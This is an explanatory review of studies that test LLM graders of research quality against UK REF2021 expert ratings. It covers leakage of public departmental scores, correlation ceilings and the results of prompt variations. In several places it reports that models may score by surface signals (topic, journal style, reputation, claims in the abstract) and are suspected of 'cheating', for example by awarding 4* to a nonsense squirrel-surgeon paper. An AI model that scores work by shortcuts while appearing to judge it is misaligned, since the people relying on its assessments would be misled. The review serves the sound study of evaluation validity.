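# Validating AI graders of research against expert panel ratings the model may already know

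## Expert panel ratings, AI graders and the ways ratings can leak

An LLM grader is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, used to score the quality of research texts. Such graders would be useful in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Researchers have written thousands of AI-safety papers, and the few people with the expertise to judge them have little time to do so. But a model will score any paper it receives, whether or not it has a good basis for the score.

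The savings from AI grading could be large. For the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF2021), the UK's national assessment of university research, 1,120 experts, mainly senior professors, spent a year scoring 185,594 pieces of work (Thelwall, 2025, *Research quality evaluation by AI in the era of large language models*). Thelwall had two OpenAI models score 107,212 journal articles from that exercise, five times each, for about $3,000 (Thelwall, 2025, *In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations*).

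Researchers usually check whether such scores are useful by comparing them with reference ratings, the scores that human experts gave the same papers. REF2021 is the largest source of reference ratings, but its results for each university department are on the web, and language models are trained on text from the web. A model that has learned the panels' results can agree with the panels without evaluating the papers, and it will have no results to recall for a paper published last week.

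### How an LLM grader works

In Thelwall's set-up, the model first receives a system prompt, a standing instruction given before any paper, adapted from REF2021's guidance for assessors. The prompt describes the model as an academic expert, defines three criteria and four grades, and asks for a score with reasons. The model then receives the words "Score this article:", followed by the title and abstract. It writes a short report, which almost always includes a score, and a program extracts the number. If the report scores the three criteria separately but gives no overall score, the program averages the three.

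Identical requests often produce different scores, so Thelwall ran each article five times and averaged the results. If the five scores are 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, the average of 3.2 places the article slightly above one that scored 3 every time. This difference is informative because it reflects how much probability the model assigns to a 4. More runs help, though each adds less than the one before. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, also use a prompt that asks for comments and a score on each criterion before the overall score, and allows fractions such as 3.5, which the human panels could not give.

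Most of these studies show the grader only the title and abstract, partly because of cost and copyright, and partly because in earlier tests ChatGPT's scores matched expert scores better when it had abstracts than when it had full papers. (Thelwall reports the opposite for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.) The ChatGPT result is odd for a tool that is supposed to assess rigour, since a reader can hardly check rigour from an abstract. Thelwall concludes that ChatGPT "is clearly not measuring the quality of an article" and is guessing from what the abstract contains. On this view the scores are indicators, which correlate with quality but don't measure it. Kousha and Thelwall say the pattern raises a suspicion that the models are "cheating" by exploiting features of a document that have nothing to do with its quality.

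### How REF2021 scored research

REF2021 covered work from 2014 to 2020. According to REF 2021's *Guide to the REF results* (2022), 157 universities and other institutions made 1,878 submissions across 34 broad fields, called Units of Assessment (UoAs). A submission is one university's entry in one UoA, usually called a "department" although it corresponds only loosely to a real one. Each department had to enter 2.5 outputs per full-time member of staff, with one to five from each person, and it chose its best. An output can be a journal article, a book, a piece of software or a performance.

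The panels judged every output on originality (how important and innovative a contribution it makes), significance (how far it has influenced knowledge, policy or practice, or could do so) and rigour (how coherent the work is and how sound its methods are). They then gave it a single grade:

- 4*: world-leading
- 3*: internationally excellent
- 2*: recognised internationally
- 1*: recognised nationally

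Work that fell below that standard or broke the eligibility rules was graded as unclassified. At least two experts from the field graded each output, according to Kousha and Thelwall. Under the panel rules, which accompany REF 2021's *Index of revisions to the ‘Panel criteria and working methods’* (2020), panel members first graded common samples to agree on what each level meant, and the panels then monitored members' scoring patterns. About £14 billion in grants depended on the outcome, so Thelwall thinks the assessors probably took the grading seriously.

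An "expert from the field" may not be an expert in the paper's speciality, though. Much AI-safety work would fall under Computer Science and Informatics, where 25 panel members assessed 7,303 outputs in REF 2021 (*Overview Report by Main Panel B and Sub-panels 7 to 12*, 2022), or about 584 readings each if every output had two readers. *Output Evaluation*, a computing panellist's account of the 2014 exercise, reports that outputs typically had at best one expert reader and two non-experts, and that less than 20% of the panellist's own allocation was in their core area. The reference rating for a paper on reward design, for example, may therefore come from a database researcher. Thelwall argues that an assessor from the right field but the wrong speciality is probably a weaker judge of rigour and originality.

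The grades are also concentrated in the top two levels. In the staff-weighted averages of REF 2021's *Summary report across the four main panels* (2022), 35.9% of UK outputs received 4*, 46.8% received 3*, 15.4% received 2* and 1.6% received 1*. In computer science, 37.6% received 4* and 49.2% received 3*.

### What is public and what is gone

Anyone can download the list of outputs, which gives standard bibliographic details for each one and the university and UoA that submitted it. REF 2021 (2020) promised in a data notice that the list would not be arranged by author, and it let universities withhold individual entries for specific reasons. Each output also has its own web page, which visitors can find by university, field or year (REF 2021, *Submissions Website Help*, 2022). The list is also available outside the official site in Jisc's *Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021 enhanced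 submissions dataset* (2023), an open file with cleaned-up details of every listed output but no scores.

The scores are in a separate spreadsheet, available through REF 2021's *Introduction to the REF results system* (2022). Since 12 May 2022 it has given each department's profile, meaning the percentage of its outputs at each grade, to one decimal place. Each department also has similar profiles for its impact outside academia and its research environment, and an overall profile combining all three. For departments that entered three people or fewer, only the overall profile is public.

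The funding bodies never published the grades of individual outputs and have since destroyed them. Research England, which ran the exercise, cited legal reasons, according to Research Professional News' *Research England cites legal reasons for deleting scores given to individual outputs*. Several researchers objected, including Chris Chambers, a metascientist at Cardiff University, who said the loss hampered evidence-based decisions about the next REF. A few people did work with the grades before they were destroyed. A contract on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site, let a research contractor use a sample of them until 29 July 2022. Steven Hill, who chairs the REF steering group, has since raised the possibility of either temporary access or a secure long-term archive for the 2029 data, according to Research Professional News' *Steven Hill responds to criticism over deletion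 of scores given to outputs*.

A profile reveals an individual output's grade only if all the department's outputs received the same grade. Otherwise, the closest public substitute is the department's average, and the largest studies use this departmental-mean proxy. For example, Birmingham City University's *UOA 11* page lists its computing outputs as 10.7% at 4*, 61.3% at 3* and 28% at 2*, for an average of 2.83. The proxy therefore assigns 2.83 to every computing article the university entered, regardless of its quality.

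### What agreement can and cannot show

In this literature, validating an LLM grader means showing that its scores agree with reference ratings. Counting exact matches is a poor way to measure agreement, because a grader that gave every output 3* would match the panels on roughly 47% of outputs without distinguishing stronger work from weaker. Real graders come close to this. Kousha and Thelwall note that models strongly favour 3* and that their individual scores are usually wrong. The useful information is in how the scores rank the outputs.

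Rank correlation measures agreement between two orderings, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to -1 (reversed). In Spearman's version, each set of scores becomes a set of ranks, and d is the gap between a paper's two ranks. With n papers and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here is a made-up case with five papers, where the expert score is an average over several readers:

| Paper | Expert score | Grader score | Expert rank | Grader rank | d² |
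| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The grader rates paper E a full star too high and gives all the papers scores within a narrow range, but it swaps only A and B. This matters little to a user deciding which papers to read first, but one who wants to know whether E is any good would first have to rescale the scores. When papers tie, they share an average rank, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau, the main alternative, counts how many pairs of papers are in the same order in both rankings. Kousha and Thelwall preferred Spearman because tau does not penalise the size of an error.

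A high ρ shows that two rankings agree, but not how the grader produced its ranking. A grader that ignored the abstract and ranked papers by their authors' university would still correlate with experts' actual scores, because strong departments produce more 4* work. Against the departmental-mean proxy, it could reach a ρ of 1. The panels' own article grades would correlate less well with that proxy because they vary within every department.

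### How ratings can leak

Leakage occurs when information about the reference ratings affects the grader's score by any route other than judging the text. In an invented example, two researchers at the University of Northmoor published "Safe exploration for warehouse robots" in a journal in 2019. Northmoor entered it in REF2021 under computer science. The panel gave it 3*, and no record of that grade survives, while Northmoor's computing outputs averaged 3.5, one of the best results in the country. Someone now pastes the paper's title and abstract into an LLM grader.

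The most direct leak would be for the model to recall a published rating. If the robot paper had first gone to a conference that posts its referees' scores online, the model might have stored the score in training and could reproduce it on seeing the title. Thelwall raises this worry about two earlier studies that used public review scores. REF2021 published no number for any single article, so the model would have to combine two stored facts, that the paper belongs to Northmoor's computing entry and that the entry averaged 3.5. Thelwall considers this unlikely, though not impossible, because one fact is in a spreadsheet and the other is on a dynamic website. Kousha and Thelwall add that Excel files are not a natural input for a language model.

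I̶n̶

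## Tests against ratings that were never published

A model cannot recall a rating that was never put online. Researchers have tested LLM graders against three sets of unpublished ratings: Thelwall's scores for 51 of his own articles, a university school's confidential reviews of its staff's work, and Thelwall's scores for 2,780 health and life-science articles. An older project had better ratings, the REF2021 panels' grades for individual articles, but it tested earlier kinds of machine learning and then had to delete the data.

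### One author grades his own articles

In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?*, Thelwall (2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on 51 of his own information-science articles from 2019 to 2024. To cover the full range of quality, he included some that journals had rejected or that he had thought too weak to submit. He graded every article by the REF2021 criteria before giving any to a model, and he marked down articles he valued if a journal had rejected them. He then loaded the assessors' guidance into ChatGPT-4, uploaded each PDF with the prompt "score this", and repeated this until every article had 15 scores. Each article needed a new chat. When he submitted several in one chat, ChatGPT returned long runs of identical scores, apparently because the earlier papers influenced the later ones.

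Single runs correlated only weakly with Thelwall's scores, at 0.281 on average (using Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their ranks). Averaging the scores from all 15 runs raised the correlation to 0.509. Two thirds of ChatGPT's scores were 3* and none was 1*, and they differed from Thelwall's by 0.8 of a star on average.

When Thelwall kept only the 34 articles he had rated 2.5* or higher, the correlation fell to 0.200, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He took this as a sign that ChatGPT has difficulty with fine distinctions. That would be a serious limit, because more than four fifths of REF2021 outputs received 3* or 4*. But the evidence is weak. Narrowing the range of quality lowers any grader's correlation, even if the grader is equally accurate throughout. And with 34 articles, the 95% confidence interval runs from -0.15 to 0.50,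 so the correlation may have fallen sharply or hardly at all.

Thelwall also read the reports and found that ChatGPT mostly repeated the claims to originality, significance and rigour that each article made. To test this, he took a rejected paper that he would have given 1.5* and changed two words throughout, so that it compared human surgeons with squirrel surgeons. ChatGPT gave it 4* and praised its "rigorous methodology". When he asked separately whether squirrels can write journal articles, ChatGPT answered that they cannot. This is only one fake paper, but ChatGPT graded it without using a relevant fact that it could state when asked.

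Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, returned to the same articles in July 2024 with three OpenAI models, 30 runs per article and different amounts of text. The "full text" left out tables, figures and references. These are the rank correlations with his own scores:

| Model | Title only | Title and abstract | Full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.434 | 0.674 | 0.625 |
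| GPT-4o-mini | not listed | 0.571 | 0.506 |
| GPT-4o | not listed | 0.678 | 0.675 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini, but its results table gives 0.571. With only 51 articles, the best figure has an uncertainty range of roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

Even the best grader here was much better at ranking articles than at scoring them. Thelwall fitted a formula to convert GPT-4o's average scores to his own scale, and the converted scores still differed from his by 0.5 of a star on average. Giving every article his average score of 2.75* would have produced an average error of about 0.7. Since he fitted the formula to the same 51 articles, its error on new ones would probably be larger.

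### Why averaging helps and full text does not

Suppose each run's score consists of a stable part, which is the model's long-run average for that article, plus random variation. If r is a single run's correlation with the human ratings, and s is the correlation between two runs, the average of k runs should correlate with the human ratings at

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)s)).

In the PDF test, ChatGPT's runs correlated with one another at only 0.245. For 15 runs, the formula predicts 0.281 × √(15/4.43), or about 0.52, and Thelwall observed 0.509. Even infinitely many runs would reach only 0.57, so the rise to 0.68 in the later test must come more from the changes in model, input and set-up than from the extra 15 runs. Averaging removes only random error, so a model that overrates fashionable topics on every run will still overrate them after 30 runs.

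The case against full text is weaker than it first appears, because the difference between abstracts and full texts was only 0.003 for GPT-4o, the best of the three models. Thelwall suggests that an abstract concentrates on an article's main contribution, while the full text adds less relevant detail. GPT-4o's scores from abstracts correlated at 0.858 with its scores from full texts, which is higher than the correlation of either set with Thelwall's own scores. The model therefore ranked the articles in much the same order whether or not its input showed how the research had been done.

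The wording of the instructions mattered more. The full REF guidance gave the best results, and a short prompt that did not ask for reasons gave by far the worst. Thelwall compares this with the finding that models do better on complex tasks when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

### Confidential reviews at Sheffield

The University of Sheffield's Information School periodically asks its staff to submit their best work for internal review, which helps it decide what to enter in the next REF. Two colleagues read each output, knowing who wrote it. The school's REF team then agrees a rating and combines the two reviews into one report. Only the reviewers, the authors and the REF team normally see the results.

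In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) obtained permission to use the ratings and reports for 58 journal articles. They placed the ratings on a four-level scale and removed the names of authors and journals from the PDFs. In March 2025 they had ChatGPT-4o, the cheaper ChatGPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score each article 30 times. The inputs were the title and abstract, the full text with and without references, and, for Gemini, the PDF.

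All ten combinations of model and input correlated positively with the school's ratings, and all but one marginal case were statistically significant. The researchers call the ChatGPT correlations moderate and the Gemini ones weaker. ChatGPT-4o produced the three highest correlations, but with only 58 articles, the confidence intervals were too wide to show which model or input was best. Gemini used very little of the scale, and when given PDFs it returned a 3 in 95.2% of runs.

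The paper's scores for each article clarify what "moderate" means here. ChatGPT-4o's full-text scores average about 3.1, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.7 from the school's lowest level to its highest. Its scores from abstracts alone average about 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3. The order is roughly right, but the differences between levels are small and the scores of individual articles overlap heavily. For example, one article from the second-lowest level averaged 3.77 from its full text, while one from the top level averaged 3.17.

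Langfeldt and colleagues found no consistent advantage for abstracts over full text, and they doubt the earlier claim that ChatGPT works better with abstracts. They suggest that a model given the full text may mistake the literature review's criticisms of other work for faults in the article itself. Full text raised ChatGPT's scores but did not bring them closer to the school's.

Two of the researchers also compared 15 human reports with 45 from the models, covering 15 articles on which the models agreed best and worst with the school. The models' reports were longer, more positive and highly standardised. In one case ChatGPT wrote about 800 words on a 180-word abstract. The models borrowed phrases such as "world-leading" from the instructions, often without explaining what they meant for the article, and offered unrequested advice even on work they gave the top score. When ChatGPT had only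 the abstract, it sometimes criticised an article for omitting details that the full text contained.

The human reports were more specific and drew on knowledge of the field. One reviewer wrote that an article's results might be useful where the authors had done the study, but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini credited the same article with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". The researchers suggest that models treat every topic as important because authors present their topics that way. That would help explain why the models so rarely give low scores, and it would be a particular problem in a field where much of the disagreement is about which problems matter.

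The researchers excluded the school's full conference papers in computing from the sample because the formulae did not convert to plain text. Those papers would have been useful for judging AI-safety papers.

### One researcher's scores for 2,780 health articles

The largest set of unpublished ratings covers REF2021's six health and life-science units of assessment, from clinical medicine to agriculture. For *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) drew 500 articles at random from each unit, which came to 2,780 after removing overlaps. Thelwall scored all of them on a nine-point version of the REF scale and adjusted the scores so that each unit's average resembled the panel's.

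These scores are the opinions of one information scientist, not a panel. The paper acknowledges that he is not an expert in any of the six fields, though he has published in four. It argues that health research has few abstract theories and that its importance is often clear from an article's abstract. If so, a non-specialist and a language model could rely on the same visible signals, such as a large trial or a common disease, and their agreement would then show only that they take the same shortcuts. Thelwall and Mohammadi partly guard against this by repeating their tests with the departmental-mean proxy, which has different weaknesses.

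The design is better for comparing models than for judging whether any of them is good. Models of about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on an organisation's own computers, performed about as well as ChatGPT and Gemini. Google's smallest model in the test, with one billion parameters, did much worse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had no clear advantage and took five to ten times as long. Averaging five scores worked better than using one in all 16 comparisons. These conclusions held under both sets of reference ratings.

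Small changes in prompt wording also mattered. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used the same articles to compare 58 prompts for Gemma 3 27b, an open model from Google. Prompts with the same meaning produced correlations with Thelwall's scores ranging from 0.176 to 0.279. Across about 1.7 million requests, the model never gave a score below 2*.

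Those correlations are far below the 0.68 from the 51 articles, and several differences could explain the gap. The model and the raters' expertise differ, and these articles had all passed journal review and a university's selection for the REF. The prompts also restricted the model to a number, and leaving out the reasons had produced the worst results on the 51 articles. Models' scores for the health articles also vary with writing style.

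### Real panel grades, before language models

Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning*, had the panels' provisional grades for individual REF2021 articles, which the later studies lack. Their main analysis used 84,966 articles from 2014 to 2018 and merged the grades into three levels (4*, 3* and anything lower). In each field, they trained programs on half the articles and used them to predict the grades of the other half. The 1,000 inputs included citation counts, the journal's name and citation rate, the authors' track records, and words and short phrases from the title and abstract.

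The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual grades ranged from 0.028 in art and design to 0.562 in clinical medicine. It was 0.382 in computer science, 0.328 in mathematics and 0.070 in philosophy. The researchers deliberately trained the programs on some panel grades and tested them on others, so leakage is not a concern. The study is useful because it shows how closely a program can match the panels without understanding an argument.

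*Can REF output quality scores be assigned by AI?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022), a longer report on the same project, concludes that the programs used the text mainly to detect the style of prestigious journals. In some fields they may also have learned to detect the names of respected methods, such as randomised controlled trials. An LLM grader whose scores correlated at 0.38 with real computing grades would therefore have matched a program built on reputation and word counts.

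When Thelwall and colleagues averaged the same predicted computing scores for each university, the correlation rose from 0.382 to 0.724. Averaging partly cancels the errors on individual articles, so a grader can rank universities well and still score individual papers poorly. The researchers recommended against using the predictions to decide grades.

### How often assessors agree

A grader's agreement with human ratings is limited by how consistent those ratings are. The REF allows a partial check of that consistency because co-authors at different universities can each submit the same article. From such cases, Thelwall and colleagues roughly estimate that separate assessments would give an article the same grade 86% of the time within one UoA and about 54% of the time in two different UoAs.

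Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most outputs receive one of two grades. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As *Do they agree?* (2015) defines it,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two assessors handed out grades at random in REF2021's national proportions, they would agree about 37% of the time. On that basis, 86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 and 54% to about 0.27.

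The first of those figures probably overstates how often individual experts agree, because two readers settle on each REF grade together, after their panel has worked to align its standards. Italy's national research assessment provides a more direct test, because it recorded each reviewer's judgement before any discussion. Its evaluation agency drew random samples of 9,199 articles from one exercise and 7,667 from the next, and sought two reviews of each article. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2018), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, reanalysed the raw data and found weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses, of only 0.27 and 0.24 between the two reviewers. The values were 0.33 and 0.24 in mathematics and informatics, and 0.09 in civil engineering in the later exercise.

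The REF's shortage of specialists extended to Thelwall's own subject, bibliometrics (the statistical study of publications). According to *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022), none of the assessors in the UoA that covers information science specialised in it. When Thelwall scored his own articles, he therefore had more relevant expertise than a REF panel would have had, but much less independence.

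Noisy ratings limit how strongly even a perfect grader can correlate with them. Suppose two assessors' scores correlate at 0.3 and their errors are independent. A grader that perfectly ranked articles by the quality both were trying to judge would correlate with either assessor at only √0.3, or about 0.55. A correlation well above that would suggest that the grader shares the assessor's errors, perhaps through leakage or because both respond to reputation.

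Agreeing with experts as well as they agree with each other is also weak evidence that a grader can judge research. In the later Italian exercise, Baccini and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.26 between the reviewers' final verdict and a formula based on citations and journal indicators, which did not use the text of the articles. The kappa between the two reviewers was about the same, at 0.24.

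### Private ratings of public articles

A model can't memorise and repeat ratings that were kept private, but it could still recognise the articles. The Sheffield and health articles were all in print before the models scored them, so the training data could have included citations to them or discussion of them. Thelwall raises the possibility that ChatGPT had learned that some of his own articles had attracted attention online or appeared in well-regarded journals, and a title might be enough for it to recall this. GPT-3.5 turbo's scores from titles alone did correlate with his at 0.43, although a title also reveals an article's topic and sometimes its method.

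The human raters also knew about reputation. Thelwall lowered some grades because journals had rejected the articles, and the Sheffield reviewers knew whose work they were reading. If a good reputation raises both the human and model scores, they will agree even if the model has not judged the text. Removing names from a PDF helps only if the model cannot identify the paper from what remains. Langfeldt and colleagues think reputation is less of a danger for single articles than for other research assessments, because models seem to store little about who wrote an article or where it appeared.

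Another weakness of the 51-article set is that a grader could rank it fairly well simply by giving higher scores to papers it recognised. Thelwall added unpublished papers specifically to supply low grades, and a model is less likely to have been trained on those. Separate results for the published and unpublished papers would be an easy way to check, but neither of his two studies reports them.

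The three sets of ratings also have Thelwall in common. He produced two of them alone, with no second rater to check their reliability against, and he took part in the Sheffield study. A model whose scores happened to match his taste in research would do well on both of his sets. None of the three samples comes from computer science, the REF field closest to AI safety. To cover computing and to compare fields on a large scale, researchers have gone back to the departmental results that anyone can download, as in the test on 107,212 REF articles.

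## The comparison with 107,212 REF articles

*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) is the largest validation of an LLM grader so far. Thelwall compared scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, averaged over five runs, with the departmental-mean proxy in all 34 UoAs. The system prompt used a different version of the REF guidance for each of the four main panels, so computing articles had the same instructions as chemistry and engineering articles. He excluded the 10% of articles in each UoA with the shortest abstracts, because many were letters or had incomplete text.

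Thelwall and his co-workers calculated the departmental averages themselves rather than taking them from the public spreadsheet. They did this for journal articles during the earlier machine-learning project, before they had to delete the panels' grades. These averages suit the task better than the public ones, which also count books, conference papers and other outputs. But the two sets correlate closely, so a model that had learned the public results could also estimate the private averages well. Using private averages therefore gives little protection against leakage.

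### Results across fields

Across all the articles together, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.420 with the proxy, compared with 0.223 for citation rates. An article's citation rate is the logarithm of one plus its citation count, divided by the average for articles from the same field and year. Without this division, older articles and articles from fields that cite heavily would look better than they are.

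The 0.420 overstates how well GPT-4o would do at comparing papers within one subject. Panels in different fields gave different average grades. For example, *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) lists averages of 3.40 for chemistry articles and 2.94 for education articles. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2025) found that ChatGPT also tends to give higher scores in most health and physical sciences than elsewhere. A grader that scored every chemistry paper above every education paper would benefit from these differences even if it could not tell good chemistry papers from bad ones. Citation rates can benefit much less, because the way they are calculated already removes most of the differences between fields.

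The average within-field correlation, weighted by field size, is 0.285 for GPT-4o and 0.252 for GPT-4o mini. In Thelwall's test, Gemma 3 27b averages 0.239 and has a positive correlation in all 34 fields.

GPT-4o's correlation was positive in 33 of the 34 UoAs and statistically significant in 31. It was higher than the correlation for long-term citation rates in 21 UoAs and for short-term rates in 26. The short-term comparison matters more in practice because people most need help with papers too new to have many citations. Combining the two models' scores worked better than either alone.

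Physics was the most substantial exception, where citations were more useful than ChatGPT. Both were compared with the same departmental averages for the same articles, so the difference cannot be explained by departments having similar averages, which in some fields lowers the correlation that any indicator can reach.

Computer Science and Informatics is one of nine fields where GPT-4o's correlation was significantly higher than that of citations. Thelwall charts the correlation for each field but does not state the exact figure for computing. The result also covers only part of the field. The version of the dataset used for Gemma has 4,122 computing articles, a little over half the number of outputs the panel assessed, and it lacks the conference papers on which much of computing relies.

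*ChatGPT estimates of the quality of published conference papers* (Thelwall, 2026) partly fills that gap. Thelwall had ChatGPT score conference papers from 2020 in 23 narrow fields where at least 30% of the indexed papers came from conferences. The scores correlated positively with citation rates in every field, which shows that they are not random. However, expert-based conference rankings agreed slightly better with citation rates than with ChatGPT's scores. The study also had no direct measure of a paper's quality, so it didn't test the scores against the judgment of anyone who had read the papers.

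Thelwall (2026), in *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality*, added ChatGPT-5 mini, which had stronger correlations overall. He also compared its average score for each department with the department's average grade. On this test ChatGPT-5 mini beat citations in 31 of the 34 fields, with correlations as high as 0.905. Kousha and Thelwall report that averaging the scores of all three models ranked the articles best.

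Five runs show only roughly how a model divides its probability among the four grades. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, tested two more direct methods on GPT-4o mini, using 96,800 of the same articles. Asking the model for the percentage chance of each grade made the correlations substantially worse. The other method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next piece of text when it writes the score. If these are 0.3 for a 4, 0.1 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 2, they are rescaled to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives a score of 3.4. This method worked slightly better than averaging ordinary scores.

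### What the proxy measures

A correlation of 0.285 sounds weak, but the proxy would hold down the correlation of even a perfect grader. Let q be the panel's grade for an article, and split it into two parts:

q = d + e,

where d is the department's average grade and e is the article's distance above or below that average. Within each department the values of e average zero, so d and e are uncorrelated and var(q) = var(d) + var(e). The correlation between the panel's own grades and the proxy is then

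cov(q, d) / (sd(q) × sd(d)) = var(d) / (sd(q) × sd(d)) = sd(d) / sd(q).

This is the ceiling correlation. It depends only on how many outputs each department had at each grade, so anyone can calculate it from the public profiles.

Suppose a field has var(d) = 0.09 and var(e) = 0.49. The standard deviation is then 0.3 of a star between departments and 0.7 between articles within a department. The variance of q is 0.58, so its standard deviation is about 0.76. The ceiling is 0.3/0.76, so a grader that reproduced every panel grade exactly would have a correlation of only 0.39 with the proxy.

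Two imperfect graders can correlate equally with the proxy even if only one of them judges the article. The honest grader judges it and reports q plus random error with a variance of 0.58. The department-only grader reports d plus random error with a variance of 1.07. Each grader's scores have a total variance of 1.16 and a covariance with d of 0.09, so each correlates with the proxy at 0.09/(0.3 × 1.08), or 0.28.

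| Grader | Correlation with the departmental mean | Correlation with the article's own grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The panel's own grades | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Honest grader | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Department-only grader | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The honest grader would be very useful for choosing which papers to read, while the department-only grader would be close to useless. Collecting more data with the same design would not distinguish them, however much was collected. Their 0.28 is also about what GPT-4o achieved within fields.

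For any grader g, with ρ for correlation and c for the ceiling,

ρ(g, q) = c × ρ(g, d) + √(1 − c²) × ρ(g, e).

The proxy measures ρ(g, d) but not ρ(g, e), the grader's ability to tell better papers from worse ones within a department, which has more than twice the weight in this example (0.92 against 0.39). With ρ(g, d) fixed at 0.28, the grader's correlation with the true grades could mathematically be anywhere from -0.77 to 0.99. A useful estimate therefore requires an assumption about how the grader works. The correlation with the true grades is the observed correlation divided by the ceiling if the grader responds to departments only through the quality of their articles, and the observed correlation multiplied by the ceiling if it responds only to departments.

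The published studies generally make the favourable assumption explicitly. Thelwall and Mohammadi write that the proxy works "in the absence of bias", in which case it only weakens the correlation. They also warn that it can mislead if a model favours one department's research for reasons such as writing style or choice of methods. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026), which reuses the large set of ChatGPT scores, lists the same two drawbacks. The weakening is the lesser problem because the ceiling indicates roughly how much to correct for it, whereas a bias of unknown size can't be corrected for in this way.

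The favourable assumption also affects comparisons between models. If neither of two graders relies on what it already knows about authors or universities, the one with the higher correlation against the proxy is better, and a large dataset is a good way to identify it. But a model could also move up the ranking by absorbing more about universities. Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) find it unsurprising in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT* that GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o mini, since a larger model can be expected to retain more from its training texts. Retaining more may make a model better at judging medical research, but it would also make it better at recalling who wrote which article.

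### Sampling the best and worst departments

Before the large study, Thelwall and Yaghi tested GPT-4o mini on up to 200 articles per field, using public departmental scores as Steven Hill of Research England had suggested. In each field they took 100 articles from the highest-scoring department or departments and 100 from the lowest-scoring, so that the departmental average was more likely to reflect the articles' individual grades. They ran each article 30 times. The correlations were positive in every field except clinical medicine (-0.12), ranging from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience.

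Leaving out the middle departments makes these correlations much higher than they would be across a whole field. The top and bottom groups were 0.99 of a star apart on average. In the worked example, taking equal numbers of articles from departments exactly one star apart would raise var(d) from 0.09 to 0.25. The ceiling would rise from 0.39 to 0.58, and the correlations of both imperfect graders from 0.28 to 0.44, although neither grader would have improved. Thelwall and Yaghi acknowledge this and compare each field's result with a ceiling for the same sample. They estimated the ceilings by drawing grades at random from each department's public profile, correlating them with the departmental averages, and repeating this 1,000 times. They also note that the design does not test whether a grader can separate more similar levels of quality.

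The sample's 200 articles come from a handful of departments, so they provide only a handful of independent departmental averages. If the top department works on different subjects from the bottom ones, the grader's scores may reflect subject rather than quality.

This may partly explain the 0.78 in psychology. The articles from the top department, at Imperial College London, were mainly neuroscience, including one on how nerve fibres regenerate in rodents with spinal cord injuries. The lower-scoring departments contributed more social science, such as a study of psychotherapists working remotely during the pandemic. GPT-4o mini often gave the Imperial articles 4* and usually gave the others 3*. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that it may give higher scores to technical or empirical work. The Imperial article it scored lowest, from the university's Centre for Psychiatry, was a large trial of music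 therapy for children with autism. The trial found no benefit, an important result for a widely used treatment.

This field also had the widest gap between its top and bottom departments, at 1.7 stars, which by itself would raise the correlation. It is hard to say how much of the 0.78 reflects judgement of individual papers.

### The reversal in clinical medicine

At first, the negative correlation in clinical medicine did not seem to be due to chance. Thelwall and Yaghi rebuilt the sample with partly different articles and got almost the same correlation. They also restored headings such as "Methods" and "Conclusions", which they had removed from the abstracts, but this changed the correlation only to -0.035.

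Thelwall and colleagues then scored 9,872 articles, nearly everything the UoA had submitted, and the correlation became positive. The Pearson correlations were 0.134 for GPT-4o mini, 0.153 for GPT-4o and 0.123 for GPT-3.5 turbo, and the ceiling was 0.226. The other two studies used Spearman correlations.

The reversal was due to two universities. Leicester had the highest average REF grade of the 31 departments but the sixth-lowest average score from ChatGPT. Warwick had the second-lowest average REF grade and the second-highest ChatGPT average. Both were in the earlier sample because their REF results were extreme. Drawing new articles from the same departments could not fix the problem, because the departments were unusual.

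Leicester's most common journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, while Warwick's was *eLife*, which covers biology more broadly. Abstracts in the first two journals mostly report what a trial found. *eLife* abstracts sometimes include explicit claims of novelty and importance, and a grader that sees only the abstract may reward those claims. Alternatively, ChatGPT may undervalue research that directly concerns patients, because medical authors have no need to explain why preventing deaths matters. The lowest-scoring articles tended to be patient studies with negative results. One concluded that a combination of a drug and radiotherapy was too toxic to study further, which is useful for other doctors to know.

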